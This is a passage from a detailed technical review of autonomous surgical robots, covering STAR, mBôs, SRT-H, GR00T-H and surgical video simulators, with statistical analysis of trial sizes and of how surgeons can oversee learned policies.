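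In the live pigs, about two-thirds of the stitches went in correctly at the first attempt, compared with a little over four-fifths on phantoms. This is a bigger improvement on the 60% of 2016 than it appears, because in the second set of experiments the instruments had less room and the cameras had a worse view. But a join takes around 20 stitches, so at this rate an operator would make about seven corrections per animal, and someone has to watch every stitch to see which ones need correcting.

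Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR was more consistent and accurate than expert surgeons on phantoms, and that the results in live animals supported this. Khanna and colleagues more modestly call the results "comparable to manual laparoscopic surgery". The modest description is safer for live animals, since STAR operated on four pigs and a surgeon on only one for comparison. The phantom results rest on many more stitches, but phantoms don't breathe or bleed. In both years, people exposed the bowel, hung up the two ends and placed the markers before STAR did the sewing, which is one part of a bowel operation.

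### Surgeon-Guided Autonomy

On 6 November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026), an American maker of joint implants, introduced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" as a new category of surgical technology. Eleven days later, two of its executives explained the idea at a health technology conference in Las Vegas, as Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next operation* (2026) reports. One of them said the technology would take burden off surgeons but never replace their judgment. Before the operation, software would use the patient's data to simulate the options. During the operation, equipment would assist with defined tasks under the surgeon's supervision. Afterwards, data from the patient's recovery would inform plans for later patients.

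This is a design goal, and no single system does all of it yet. The other executive, the surgeon Jonathan Vigdorchik, said that some measurements still reach the surgical robot via a sheet of paper. He has performed about 10,000 operations and relies on memory to recall how similar patients fared. Both details matter for oversight, because a robot will follow a wrongly copied number as exactly as a correct one, and a surgeon who approves a plan without good records of how earlier plans turned out is partly guessing.

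The closest example is mBôs, a knee-replacement robot that Zimmer Biomet acquired when it bought Monogram Technologies. It has a semi-autonomous version and an autonomous version, which are easy to confuse.

The FDA cleared the semi-autonomous version in March 2025. The public summary of that decision, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a procedure much like the TSolution One's until cutting begins. The surgeon uses a CT scan to choose the type and size of implant, place it on a virtual bone and set the order of the cuts, then registers the real bone with a probe. The software also checks the surgeon's plan and warns if the implant is the wrong size or a cut would notch the thigh bone.

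The robot arm then holds a saw in line with the planned cut and adjusts the saw's position if the leg moves. The surgeon presses a foot pedal to advance the saw, which can travel only along straight paths within the bone. The surgeon can remove the saw from the cut by reversing it with the pedal or pulling it back by hand. The arm also has protective stops. mBôs gives the surgeon less control over where the saw goes than the older Mako robot, with which the FDA compared it. With Mako, the surgeon pushes the saw by hand and can move it freely inside a virtual boundary.

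Surgeons and other staff tested this version on artificial knees and cadaver knees. The summary reports that all of them completed the procedures successfully, but it gives no measurements of how far the cuts departed from the plan. Cadavers are a reasonable way to test whether a saw cuts where it should, but they can't show how patients walk a year later, which is the kind of outcome on which ROBODOC did badly.

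The autonomous version has been used on patients in India. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that the trial covers 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up, and quotes Monogram's founder calling the first operation "flawless". Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced in April that the trial had enrolled all its patients. A trial of this size can detect common problems, but a complication that occurred in none of the 102 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. Three months is also too short to find out whether implants work loose.

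The company has described the autonomous version inconsistently. In its April statement it called mBôs "surgeon-guided, autonomous", but in Zimmer Biomet's *ZBH Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) it described the robot to investors as "fully autonomous". On the six-level scale, full autonomy means that no surgeon is needed, and nothing about the Indian trial suggests that. The FDA's summary doesn't show how a surgeon would stop this version, because the pedal it describes belongs to the semi-autonomous one.

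Whether the robot is cleared depends on the version. The FDA clears devices, and "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" is a marketing category. The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version in 2025. However, in its undated *monogram customer preference testing screener*, a web page that recruits surgeons to try out the robot, Zimmer Biomet states that the FDA has not cleared the Monogram system and that the system is not for sale. On the earnings call, the company expected US approval and launch of the semi-autonomous version in early 2027. In August 2026, it still expected to file for clearance "in the very near future" (Zimmer Biomet, 2026). The most likely explanation is that the 2025 clearance covers mBôs only with Monogram's own implants, and that Zimmer Biomet wants to sell it with other implants.

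### Why a plan can be checked, and a policy's next second cannot

With all these robots, the surgeon inspects an explicit description of the result before the robot touches the tissue. The description might be a cavity of a certain shape, a flat cut at a certain angle or a row of stitches a few millimetres apart. The surgeon therefore does most of the judging beforehand, without time pressure, and a colleague can look at the same plan and object to it. During the operation, the surgeon mainly has to notice whether the robot is still following the plan. This is easier than judging each movement, but it still depends on how quickly the surgeon can react.

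A plan also lets engineers measure errors. They can compare the cavity the robot milled with the planned one and report the difference in millimetres, and they can do the same with the gaps between stitches. When something goes wrong, the records help to show whether the surgeon chose a bad position for the implant, the registration was off or the robot strayed from its path. This helps to settle who is responsible when a robot carries out a good plan badly. But the German trial shows the danger of relying on such measurements. The robot did better than the surgeons on the measures the plan defined, which did not include the torn muscles.

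Bone suits this form of oversight because six numbers are enough to map a plan from the scan onto the patient, and they stay valid for as long as the clamp holds. Bowel has no equivalent set of numbers, because each part of it can move separately and the position of the tenth stitch depends partly on the first nine. STAR tracks the markers and offers new plans as the tissue moves, so the surgeon approves a plan that the robot's own stitching will soon make out of date. Soft tissue also matters in knee surgery. Vigdorchik told the Las Vegas audience that the feel of muscles and ligaments during the operation can force changes to a careful plan.

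Khanna and colleagues observe that most of the more autonomous robots on the market work on hard tissue and do tasks that involve simpler handling than keyhole surgery on soft organs. The AquaBeam, a water-jet robot for the prostate, is a partial exception. The surgeon marks the angle, depth and outline of the area to remove, and the robot cannot go outside those limits. It can work on soft tissue because the prostate stays more or less where it is and the robot only has to hollow out the marked area, without grasping, pulling aside or sewing anything. How far the target moves during the task therefore matters more than whether it is hard or soft.

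A policy trained on recordings produces no comparable plan for the surgeon to approve. The appendix policy of Yee and colleagues made a new prediction every 0.3 seconds on live rabbits, so a surgeon who wanted to approve each predicted movement would have to do so about 2,000 times in ten minutes. Slowing the robot down would not solve the problem, because each prediction is a list of 16 small displacements. The list shows where the tip of the instrument is about to go, but not which structure the robot will cut a minute later. That information doesn't exist yet, because each new prediction depends on a camera image that the robot hasn't taken.

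Engineers can partly make up for the lack of an approved plan when a robot runs a learned policy. They can run the policy in a simulator to preview what it might do, although the preview is only as good as the simulated tissue. They can write a separate program that blocks any movement into a forbidden zone, but someone has to draw the zone, and on soft tissue the zone moves with the tissue. Some learned systems, including SRT-H, also produce a short written instruction for the next step, which a surgeon can read and overrule, but an instruction such as "cut the duct" doesn't specify where along the duct to cut.

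Khanna and colleagues doubt that AI can ever replicate a surgeon's skill, because surgeons learn much of it through practice and can't put it into words. This is a good argument against expecting a planner to cover a whole soft-tissue operation, since engineers can program only what someone can explain. The argument is weaker against imitation learning, in which the robot copies the surgeon's movements without anyone having to explain them. But without that explanation, the supervising surgeon has no plan to read beforehand.

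## SRT-H: gallbladder clipping and cutting learned from 18,000 demonstrations

SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) is a system that clips and cuts the two tubes attached to a gallbladder. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical trained it on about 18,000 short recordings and published their results on pig gallbladders in July 2025. One part outputs a short written instruction every few seconds, and another turns it into movement. The team first had to work around a fault in the robot's own measurements.

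### Relative movements

The da Vinci Research Kit measures its set-up joints, which bend when staff push the arms into place by hand before a session, with only simple sensors, so the readings are inaccurate. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that the resulting error in an instrument's calculated position can reach five centimetres.

A policy can specify a movement in absolute terms, as a point in front of the camera, or in relative terms, such as three millimetres to the left of where the instrument is now. Let p be the instrument's true position and b the measurement error, which stays roughly constant until someone moves the set-up joints. The recording then contains p + b. If the error has changed to b′ by the day of the test, a robot that goes to the recorded point will miss by b − b′. In a relative movement from p₁ to p₂, the error cancels:

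(p₂ + b) − (p₁ + b) = p₂ − p₁

An error in angle doesn't cancel completely, but it does little harm over short distances. A tilt of one degree shifts the end of a ten-millimetre movement by less than 0.2 millimetres.

Kim and colleagues checked this by recording a figure-of-eight movement, shifting the arms to two other positions and replaying it. The absolute version's error rose from 0.6 millimetres to 1.9 and 2.8, while the relative versions' errors stayed between 0.7 and 0.9.

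The choice made a much bigger difference to trained policies. One person recorded 224 demonstrations of lifting the corner of a rubber pad, 250 of picking up a needle and passing it to the other gripper, and 500 of tying a knot. The policies used the transformer design ACT and took in only camera images, including two from wrist cameras, which are mounted on the instruments.

| Version of the policy | Needle passed to the other gripper | Knot tied |
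|---|---|---|
| Absolute movements | 0 of 9 | 0 of 20 |
| Movements relative to the tool | 5 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
| Hybrid | 9 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
| Hybrid, without wrist cameras | 6 of 9 | 4 of 20 |

With absolute movements, the instruments almost always missed their target and often ran into the rubber pad. The tool-relative version had trouble when the gripper turned by about 90 degrees to pass the needle, probably because the policy had to infer the tool's orientation from the image to move it in the right direction. The hybrid version avoids this by measuring position changes along the camera's axes and angle changes from the tool's current orientation.

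Clinical da Vinci recordings look less promising as training data than Kim and colleagues hoped when they used relative movements to avoid having to correct the joint readings. Surgeons don't normally use wrist cameras, so this large store of recordings lacks those views, and without them the policy tied only four knots in 20 attempts. The wrist cameras probably helped by showing depth. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a policy that first learns to reconstruct three-dimensional shape from the two views of an ordinary stereo endoscope, and reports comparable or better performance without wrist cameras.

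The 2024 system had another limit, which was that it responded only to the current images and could not take instructions from a person.

### A sentence between two policies

The gallbladder stores bile. A tube called the cystic duct carries bile in and out, and the cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon has to close both with clips and cut them.

SRT-H does this in 17 tasks, which *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists in its description of the recordings. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to spread the tubes apart. It places two clips near the bottom of the left tube and a third near the top, returning to a home position after each clip, then cuts the tube and returns again. It then clips and cuts the right tube in the same way. The 17 tasks are one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to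 the home position, and nearly all the surgical risk is in the nine that handle tissue.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, split the work between a high-level policy, which chooses an instruction, and a low-level policy, which moves the instruments. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the details. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes in the five most recent endoscope images and produces three outputs:

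- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", from 18 kinds of movement;
- a correction flag, which is either true or false.

The low-level policy receives the task instruction if the flag is false, and the corrective instruction instead if it is true.

The low-level policy combines the sentence with the current images from the endoscope and the wrist cameras. A small language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers s, and these numbers rescale the features F that an image network has extracted:

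F′ = γ(s) · F + β(s)

The network learns the functions γ and β in training. The same image can therefore lead to different movements depending on the sentence. A transformer predicts about two seconds of motion from F′. The robot carries out roughly the first 30 steps when grasping, or 20 when clipping and cutting, before the transformer predicts again.

This split suits a procedure in which many moments look alike. For example, an image of the applier at its home position may not show whether the next step is to place the second clip or the third. The high-level policy can specialise in identifying the next step, while the low-level policy handles movements lasting a second or two.

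### Eighteen thousand demonstrations by two people

The recordings come from 34 pig gallbladders that a commercial supplier sold with the liver attached. They comprise 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, so the average demonstration lasts around four seconds. ZME Science reports over 16,000 demonstrations, possibly from an earlier version of the collection.

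Hansen and colleagues state that two non-clinical research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot in the recordings. One of them made 94% of the demonstrations. Mezha's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*, which draws on a report in The Guardian, is therefore wrong to say that the robots trained on footage of doctors. Using so few demonstrators probably made the training easier, because the demonstrations varied less in style. But because neither demonstrator was a surgeon, the recordings contain very little of a surgeon's judgement about difficult cases.

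The assistants avoided such cases by excluding about 10% of the gallbladders, for example because the artery branched or crossed the duct. They also cut away the surrounding tissue before recording until both tubes were clearly visible. A third robot arm held the tissue upright, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp stopped bile from running out.

Most of the clips and cuts were practice movements. To get many demonstrations from each gallbladder, the assistants used clips that could not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only in the last demonstration of each task, so the 34 gallbladders supplied at most 68 real cuts. For the practice cuts, the team edited the recorded jaw opening to show the scissors closing smoothly and completely. The policy could learn from this where and when to close the scissors, but hardly anything about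 what happens to tissue as it is cut. Yee and colleagues had the same shortage in their rabbit recordings.

For the recovery demonstrations, the assistant deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, such as beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, and then showed how to get back and finish the task. These recordings address compounding error because they cover states that smooth demonstrations never reach. The team kept them in separate folders and, in training, set the flag to true for recovery recordings and false for standard ones. The high-level policy learned from this flag when a correction was needed.

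An assistant who stages errors has to guess which ones the policy will make, so the team also ran the system, had people correct its instructions, and retrained the high-level policy on those corrections. This is DAgger (training on expert corrections in the states a policy actually reaches) with sentences instead of movements. Spoken corrections are much less work for the expert, because saying "move right arm to the right" takes a second and doesn't require controlling the instruments. Axel Krieger, one of the developers, told Medical Design Briefs that the system no longer needed these corrections by the time of the tests.

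### An error and its correction

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows a run in which the clip applier moved toward the duct and the artery at once. If its jaws had closed there, one clip would have pinched both together.

Up to that point the flag was false, and the low-level policy was following a task instruction to clip one tube. At the next update, the high-level policy processed its five images, set the flag to true and issued a corrective instruction. The low-level policy then received only a sentence about which way to move the gripper, and it produced the kind of movement that people had made after such sentences in the recovery demonstrations. When the applier was clear of the second tube, the high-level policy set the flag back to false and returned to the task instruction, and the applier closed on one tube.

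The correction worked because the jaws were still open. An error that begins just after an update can continue for almost three seconds before the high-level policy runs again. If each step lasts a thirtieth of a second, as in the recordings, the low-level policy executes four or five chunks in that time, which may be enough to close a clip. Moving the arm afterwards does not remove the clip. The other recoveries on the project page, from a missed grasp and from an applier that overshot its target, also happened before the error had damaged anything.

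### Eight out of eight

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks without anyone steering it on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure, and Mezha reports that a run took just over five minutes.

People still had to load new clips and swap the clip applier for the scissors, jobs that a nurse normally does, and the system paused to let them. Six clips and two cuts require at least three changes of instrument. ZME Science mistakenly lists tool-switching among the robot's own achievements.

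The team also made a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon. They altered the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother than the surgeon's, but it was nearly 41% slower. If the same gap applied to the full runs, it would add about a minute and a half, which hardly matters. Smoothness doesn't matter much in itself either, because a smooth movement can still put a clip in the wrong place.

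The high-level policy chose the right task instruction 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right corrective instruction 70% of the time. A five-minute run contains about 100 updates, so the expected errors per procedure are about three wrong task instructions and five wrong flags. All eight procedures still succeeded, so most of these mistakes must have been harmless, or the next update must have fixed them. Some of the six corrections per procedure may have been unnecessary, since a wrong flag can start a correction when nothing has gone wrong.

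Kim and colleagues tested four reduced versions of SRT-H to find out which parts of the design mattered. One had no corrective instructions, one had no wrist cameras, one had a high-level policy without the later training on human corrections, and one used a single policy instead of two. They concluded that the two-level design made the system better at recovering from bad positions.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives real-robot results on three of the tasks for the version without wrist cameras. That version placed the first clip in three of three trials, placed the third clip in two of three and cut the duct in two of three, succeeding in seven of nine trials overall. The full system completed the same three tasks in all eight of its runs, or 24 out of 24. If the trials were comparable and the cameras made no difference, both failures would fall among the nine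 trials without cameras about 7% of the time. These results also suggest that the cameras help, but the evidence is weaker than in the knot-tying test.

### How many successes show that a robot is safe

If a robot fails with probability p in each procedure and the procedures are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails in one procedure out of twelve would still get through eight in a row about half the time. The usual way to find the highest failure rate that fits the results is to ask which p would make such a run as rare as 5%:

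(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight successes in eight trials rule out only failure rates above 31%, with one-sided 95% confidence. The true failure rate may be far lower.

Counting individual tasks instead of whole procedures adds no information about how often a whole procedure succeeds. The robot completed 136 tasks (eight procedures of 17 tasks each) without a final failure, and the same formula with n = 136 gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. But a robot that fails 2.2% of tasks completes all 17 only 69% of the time, so the upper bound on the failure rate per procedure is still 31%.

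The number of trials needed rises quickly as the permitted failure rate falls.

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 31% | 8 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure would raise the number of procedures needed to show a failure rate below 1% to 473. Each gallbladder can be clipped and cut only once, so a test of this size would use hundreds of organs, and any change to the policy would in principle require a new test. This is a good reason to test policies in simulation as well, but the results can be inaccurate. Zbinden and colleagues built a simulator that generates video of what the robot's movements would do, and it overestimated success rates on practice stitching by an average of 14 percentage points.

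The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the robot will meet later. Here they differed from surgery in ways that more trials of the same kind would not reveal. If the team screened the test gallbladders as it had screened the others, the results apply only to the roughly 90% with ordinary anatomy. A robot that never failed on those and always failed on the rest would have a perfect test record but fail in about one procedure in ten.

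The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing during the tests. The team used red dye to imitate blood, and Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot handled both the dye and changed starting positions. This is evidence that the policy does not depend on one exact appearance. But dye is easier to deal with than blood that keeps flowing and has to be sucked away before anyone can see the artery.

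Success is also easier to achieve without blood pressure. Zbinden and colleagues judged videos of the first clip by whether the applier closed round the correct tube and the clip stayed on when the applier opened. A loose clip can meet that standard on a dead pig's artery, but could let the artery bleed in a living patient. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that the tissue came from a butcher shop and that live animals were the next step.

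SRT-H also performed only a small part of the operation. *Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy*, a study of 33 gallbladder removals by one surgeon, divides the operation into seven steps:

1. exposing the gallbladder;
2. removing any adhesions (bands of scar tissue);
3. clearing the tissue around the duct and artery;
4. closing and cutting the duct;
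5. closing and cutting the artery;
6. separating the gallbladder from the liver;
7. taking it out.

SRT-H does steps 4 and 5. People had already done step 3, in which the surgeon determines which tubes lead to the gallbladder and may be cut. The robot therefore started after one of the most important judgements in the operation, with two clearly separated tubes that both had to be cut.

### How much the sentence controls

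Krieger argues that language keeps the surgeon in control, because the robot offers "transparency and a clear communication channel". The instructions let a supervising surgeon read what the robot is about to do, which most learned policies don't allow. If the screen shows "cut left tube" when that tube has only two clips, the surgeon can see that the robot has skipped a step and stop it before the scissors reach the tube. Errors in the order of steps are easier to catch in words than in the movement of an instrument, which may look normal until the last second.

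The surgeon has to watch the video to see an error of position, such as a clip going on several millimetres too high, because the sentence describes so little of the movement. The high-level policy chooses between about 35 sentences, for 17 tasks and 18 corrections. The 2024 system used 20 numbers for each moment of movement, ten per arm (three for position, six for orientation and one for the jaws). If SRT-H uses the same format, two seconds of motion at 30 moments per second take 1,200 numbers.

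The sentence also doesn't identify the tube. The labels in the recordings are "left tube" and "right tube" because the left one is usually the duct and the right one usually the artery. If the left tube were the main bile duct, which must not be cut, the instruction would read the same as in a normal operation, and a surgeon who checked only the words would approve it.

Even a sensible sentence may have less effect on the movement than it appears to. In the training data, the image alone is often enough to identify the task. For example, an applier beside a tube with no clips on it is about to place the first clip. A network can then predict the recorded movement quite well while making little use of the words. The corrective instructions make this harder, because the same view can call for different movements. Engineers could measure the effect of the words by pausing the robot, giving the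 low-level policy several different sentences for the same image, and comparing the movements it predicts. If the movements barely changed, overriding the sentence would give the surgeon very little control.

*SutureBot* (2025) describes a robot that stitches practice pads using a similar two-level design. When a person replaced the high-level policy and chose the instructions by hand, the results closely matched those of the automatic version. The developers took this as a sign that their high-level policy was about as good as a person. It also means that a person who controlled every instruction could not noticeably improve the stitching, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the low-level policy, where overriding the instructions has little effect.

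*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested spoken commands for moving a surgical camera, with ten trials of each command. The policy succeeded in all ten trials of "focus", "overview" and "stop", eight out of ten when it had to search for an instrument's tip or follow it, and five out of ten when it had to level the horizon. The operator's commands were all clear, but the policy often failed to level the view because the image didn't clearly show which way was up. It had trouble searching and following partly because it used only the current image and kept no record of where it had already looked.

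The perfect score for "stop" is encouraging, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A surgeon should not have to rely on a learned policy's response to the word to stop the robot. A switch that cuts power to the motors, or a separate program that halts them, works even when the policy has gone wrong, which is when the surgeon is most likely to need it.

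## Learning from pooled recordings and ordinary surgical video

SRT-H learned from about 20 hours of recordings that two people made of one procedure on one type of robot. A policy for other operations, robots and patients would need much more varied demonstrations. Researchers have tried to get these by pooling recordings from many laboratories and companies, and by estimating how instruments moved in ordinary surgical video, which has no measurements of their movements.

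### Three hours for a decade

For more than ten years, the standard data set for surgical robot learning was JIGSAWS, a collection of 103 recordings of practice tasks on a da Vinci, about three hours in total. Later sets are larger but still small. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the SutureBot stitching set at about six hours and describes ImitateCholec, the recordings behind SRT-H, as the largest public set from a single robot. By contrast, researchers in general-purpose robotics have pooled more than a million demonstrations in one collection.

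Hospitals need ethics board approval to record patients for research, and must follow privacy rules. Manufacturers decide who can read the kinematics of a clinical robot. Even laboratories with their own robots usually have to write the recording software themselves, because manufacturers build these machines for surgery, not research.

*SutureBot* describes 1,890 demonstrations on a practice pad, 454 of which start from a failure and show how to recover. The project also tested a way for a surgeon to direct a learned policy. A person clicked on the points where the needle should enter and leave, and software marked them on the camera image. The researchers also drew the targets on the pad in ultraviolet ink, which was invisible during the run, so that they could measure the error without helping the policy. With the on-screen marks, the average entry error fell from 3.2 millimetres to 1.3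 for ACT (the transformer design that SRT also used) and from 3.9 to 1.0 for π₀, a general vision-language-action model.

Such a mark specifies a location that SRT-H's written instructions do not give, but the marks did not make the policies more reliable. ACT pulled the needle through in seven of ten trials with the marks and nine of ten without them.

### 780 hours from 20 kinds of robot

Open-H-Embodiment, released in April 2026, combines 119 data sets from more than 50 institutions and 20 robot platforms. Its 780 hours are divided as follows.

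| Setting | Hours | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on patients | 499 | 11 |
| Phantoms and practice tasks | 119 | 57 |
| Simulators | 84 | 18 |
| Tissue outside the body | 75 | 27 |
| Live animals | 3 | 6 |

CMR Surgical, the British maker of the Versius robot, supplied 489 of the 499 hours of patient recordings, which cover gallbladder, womb and prostate removals and hernia repairs. The other institutions supplied most of the variety in robots and tasks, but they recorded largely on phantoms, dead tissue and simulators. The total hours for each operation can therefore mislead. Of the 172 hours of gallbladder surgery, only about 79 show patients, and about 69 come from simulators.

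The pool eases the shortage but does not give access to the largest store of recorded robotic operations, because Intuitive is not among the contributing institutions. Intuitive's clinical da Vinci Xi robot appears in about 13 minutes of video from real operations, and the released files contain no measured kinematics for those operations. Nearly all the da Vinci motion data come from research kits in laboratories.

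Pooled recordings also can't all be interpreted the same way. Surgeons regularly press a clutch to reposition their hands without moving the instruments, which makes parts of some motion records invalid. The operators included both expert surgeons and machine-learning researchers. Nelson and colleagues converted everything to one file format and documented such details for each data set.

### GR00T-H

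To test whether the pooled recordings help, the team used them to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model. They started from GR00T-N1.6, which NVIDIA had trained on many kinds of robot, and trained it further on 601 hours of real surgical recordings. About 500 of those hours came from Versius, but the team limited them to a fifth of the training steps so that one robot would not dominate. The other four-fifths used about 100 hours recorded mostly in laboratories, so laboratory tasks influenced GR00T-H more than the many real operations in its training data did.

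Like SRT, GR00T-H predicts relative movements. Its network also has a separate final layer for each robot set-up, because cables stretch and wear differently even on two robots of the same model. Before each test, the team trained GR00T-H further on demonstrations of the task being tested.

In the main test, each policy had 20 attempts at a complete stitch on a practice pad. It had to pick up the needle, pass it to the other gripper, drive it through the wound, pull it out and tie a knot, and an attempt ended at the first failure. GR00T-H completed the handover in all 20 attempts, drove the needle through the wound in 12, and tied the knot in five (25%). ACT and the original GR00T-N1.6 each drove the needle through the wound in four attempts, but neither completed a stitch. A fourth policy, built on a video-generating model, also completed none.

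With five successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Two equally good policies would show a gap of five successes to none, or larger, about 5% of the time. GR00T-H was also compared with three other policies, so this result alone is weak evidence that it is better. There is stronger evidence from a comparison on three different robots, where GR00T-H did better overall than GR00T-N1.6. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

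ACT also did worse than in its originally published tests. Since then, the instruments had worn and the team had replaced the wrist cameras with slightly different ones. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that varied training data make a policy less sensitive to ageing hardware, which would be valuable in a hospital. ACT's drop in performance also means that a success rate measured on one robot may not hold on the same robot a few months later.

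The team then tested GR00T-H on pork belly with the skin on. They divided a stitch into 29 steps, tried each step ten times and found an average success rate of 64%. They scored each step separately, so this figure doesn't measure how often the robot completed the whole sequence. GR00T-H succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the knot-tying steps, but in only two and three out of ten at the two steps that cut the thread. Ten of the steps had success rates between 20% and 80%. Multiplying those ten rates shows that even if the other 19 steps never failed, the robot would complete the whole sequence about once in 4,500 attempts. Retries would improve this, but the policy has no way to detect and respond to torn tissue or a broken instrument.

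### Testing a policy inside generated video

Real tests are slow because someone has to reset the robot and replace the tissue after every attempt. Nelson and colleagues therefore also used the pool to train a simulator, called Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, that generates video. It takes one image o and 12 movements a, and produces the next 12 images:

(ôₜ₊₁, …, ôₜ₊₁₂) = W(oₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊₁₁)

Here W is the trained video model. To test a policy, engineers give the policy the last image W generated, let it predict more movements, and feed those back into W to generate the next images. A person or a second program then judges whether the policy succeeded in the generated video. Engineers don't have to specify how stiff the tissue is, because W has learned from recordings how tissue looks when an instrument moves it.

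Zbinden and colleagues compared their simulator, an earlier one of this kind, with a real robot. They tested three policies at two stages of training on four stitching tasks. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.72, which means the simulated rates account for about half of the variation in the real ones. The correlation was 0.84 for knot tying but only 0.47 for passing the needle between grippers. On pig gallbladders, the simulator gave eight successes in nine trials, one more than the real robot, but nine trials are too few for a firm conclusion.

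This is accurate enough to help engineers decide which versions of a policy to test on the robot. Nelson and colleagues used the earlier simulator this way while developing GR00T-H, and then measured its success on real robots. Simulated scores alone would have overstated its performance, because engineers who pick the highest-scoring of many versions tend to pick ones that benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

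Those mistakes mostly make the policy look better than it is. In some generated videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that was not lined up with it. The average overestimate rose from 14 to 32.5 percentage points when Zbinden and colleagues trained the simulator without recordings of failed attempts. A video model trained only on successful grasps tends to generate more of them. This is a serious problem for the larger simulator, because the pooled recordings also consist mostly of successes.

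The team also ran a weaker test of the larger simulator, replaying recorded movements for 72 frames, or about seven seconds, and comparing the generated images with the real ones pixel by pixel. The generated images stayed close to the real ones on practice tasks and drifted more on tissue. Pixel comparisons are a poor measure of surgical accuracy, because an instrument drawn three millimetres from its true position changes only a small part of the picture.

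In October 2026, NVIDIA released a successor, Cosmos3-H-Dreams, trained on video and motion data from Versius gallbladder operations on patients. According to Xu Chao's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *NVIDIA Launches AI Simulator for Clinical Surgery* (2026), the simulator responds to instrument commands in real time on a single graphics processor. It covers one operation with one pair of instruments, a grasper and an electric hook. NVIDIA warns that realistic images don't prove that the mechanics are accurate and that nobody has validated the simulator for patient care. A generated artery may bleed convincingly if the training video contains similar bleeds, but the simulator can't be used to determine how hard a robot can pull on a real artery before it tears.

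### Recovering movement from video

All of this still depends on recordings with kinematics. Hospitals and websites hold far more surgical video without kinematics, and a Johns Hopkins group has tried to work out the missing movements from the images. Their first method was *SurgiPose* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and an improved version is part of SurgVIL (Chen and colleagues, August 2026).

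The method needs a computer model of the instrument that software can draw in any position. To make one, the SurgiPose team rendered 10,000 random wrist and jaw positions in a simulator, each from 12 viewpoints, and trained a network to reproduce them. Given a surgical video, the software then

1. finds the outline of the instrument in the first frame;
2. makes 324 starting guesses, from nine positions and 36 rotations;
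3. draws the instrument for each guess and adjusts its position, angles and jaws to reduce the mismatch with the real image;
4. keeps the best match and uses it as the starting guess for the next frame.

The adjustment is efficient because the software can calculate how a small change in each quantity would change the mismatch. SurgVIL measures the mismatch in frame t as

0.5 · (1 − SSIM) + 1.0 · Dice + 0.05 · ρ(ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁)

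SSIM is the similarity between the drawn and real images and equals 1 when they are identical. Dice measures how poorly the two outlines overlap. The vector ξₜ is the instrument's movement since the previous frame, and ρ penalises sudden changes in it, because instruments usually move smoothly.

Depth is the hardest quantity to recover from a single camera. An instrument of width w at distance z appears with width s = f·w/z, where f depends on the lens. A 5% error in the apparent width therefore produces about a 5% error in distance, or five millimetres at ten centimetres. SurgiPose tended to place the instrument too far away. SurgVIL corrects this with a linear adjustment, z_true ≈ a·z_estimated + b, which the team fitted to simulated images.

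The average position error in SurgVIL is 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 for curved scissors, which the team had to measure and model by hand. These errors are larger than the width of many structures a surgeon has to avoid. The estimates can still be useful because the policy learns relative movements, in which a constant error cancels out, though an error that changes during the clip does not. In SurgiPose, the average error when lifting tissue was 9.7 millimetres, but it had reached 15.3 by the end of the movement.

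The remaining errors affected the robot's behaviour. A policy trained on SurgiPose's estimates lifted the tissue in seven of ten trials, compared with ten of ten for a policy trained on measured motion. The first policy picked up a needle in six of ten trials and the second in eight. The SurgiPose team call these rates comparable, but ten trials are too few to rule out a large difference. In the failed lifts, the robot tended to push the tissue away, as one would expect from a policy trained on incorrect depth estimates.

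### What the added video contributed

SurgVIL combines movements estimated from surgical video with demonstrations that Chen and colleagues recorded on phantoms with accurate kinematics. Each training step uses equal numbers of samples from each source, but errors on the video samples count half as much.

The team tested three policies on picking up a needle from pig liver and gallbladder. The table gives successes in 20 trials.

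| Training data | ACT | π₀ | GR00T-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 phantom recordings | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000 phantom recordings | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 500 phantom recordings and 500 videos, movements set to zero | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 500 phantom recordings and 500 videos, movements estimated | 10 | 5 | 10 |

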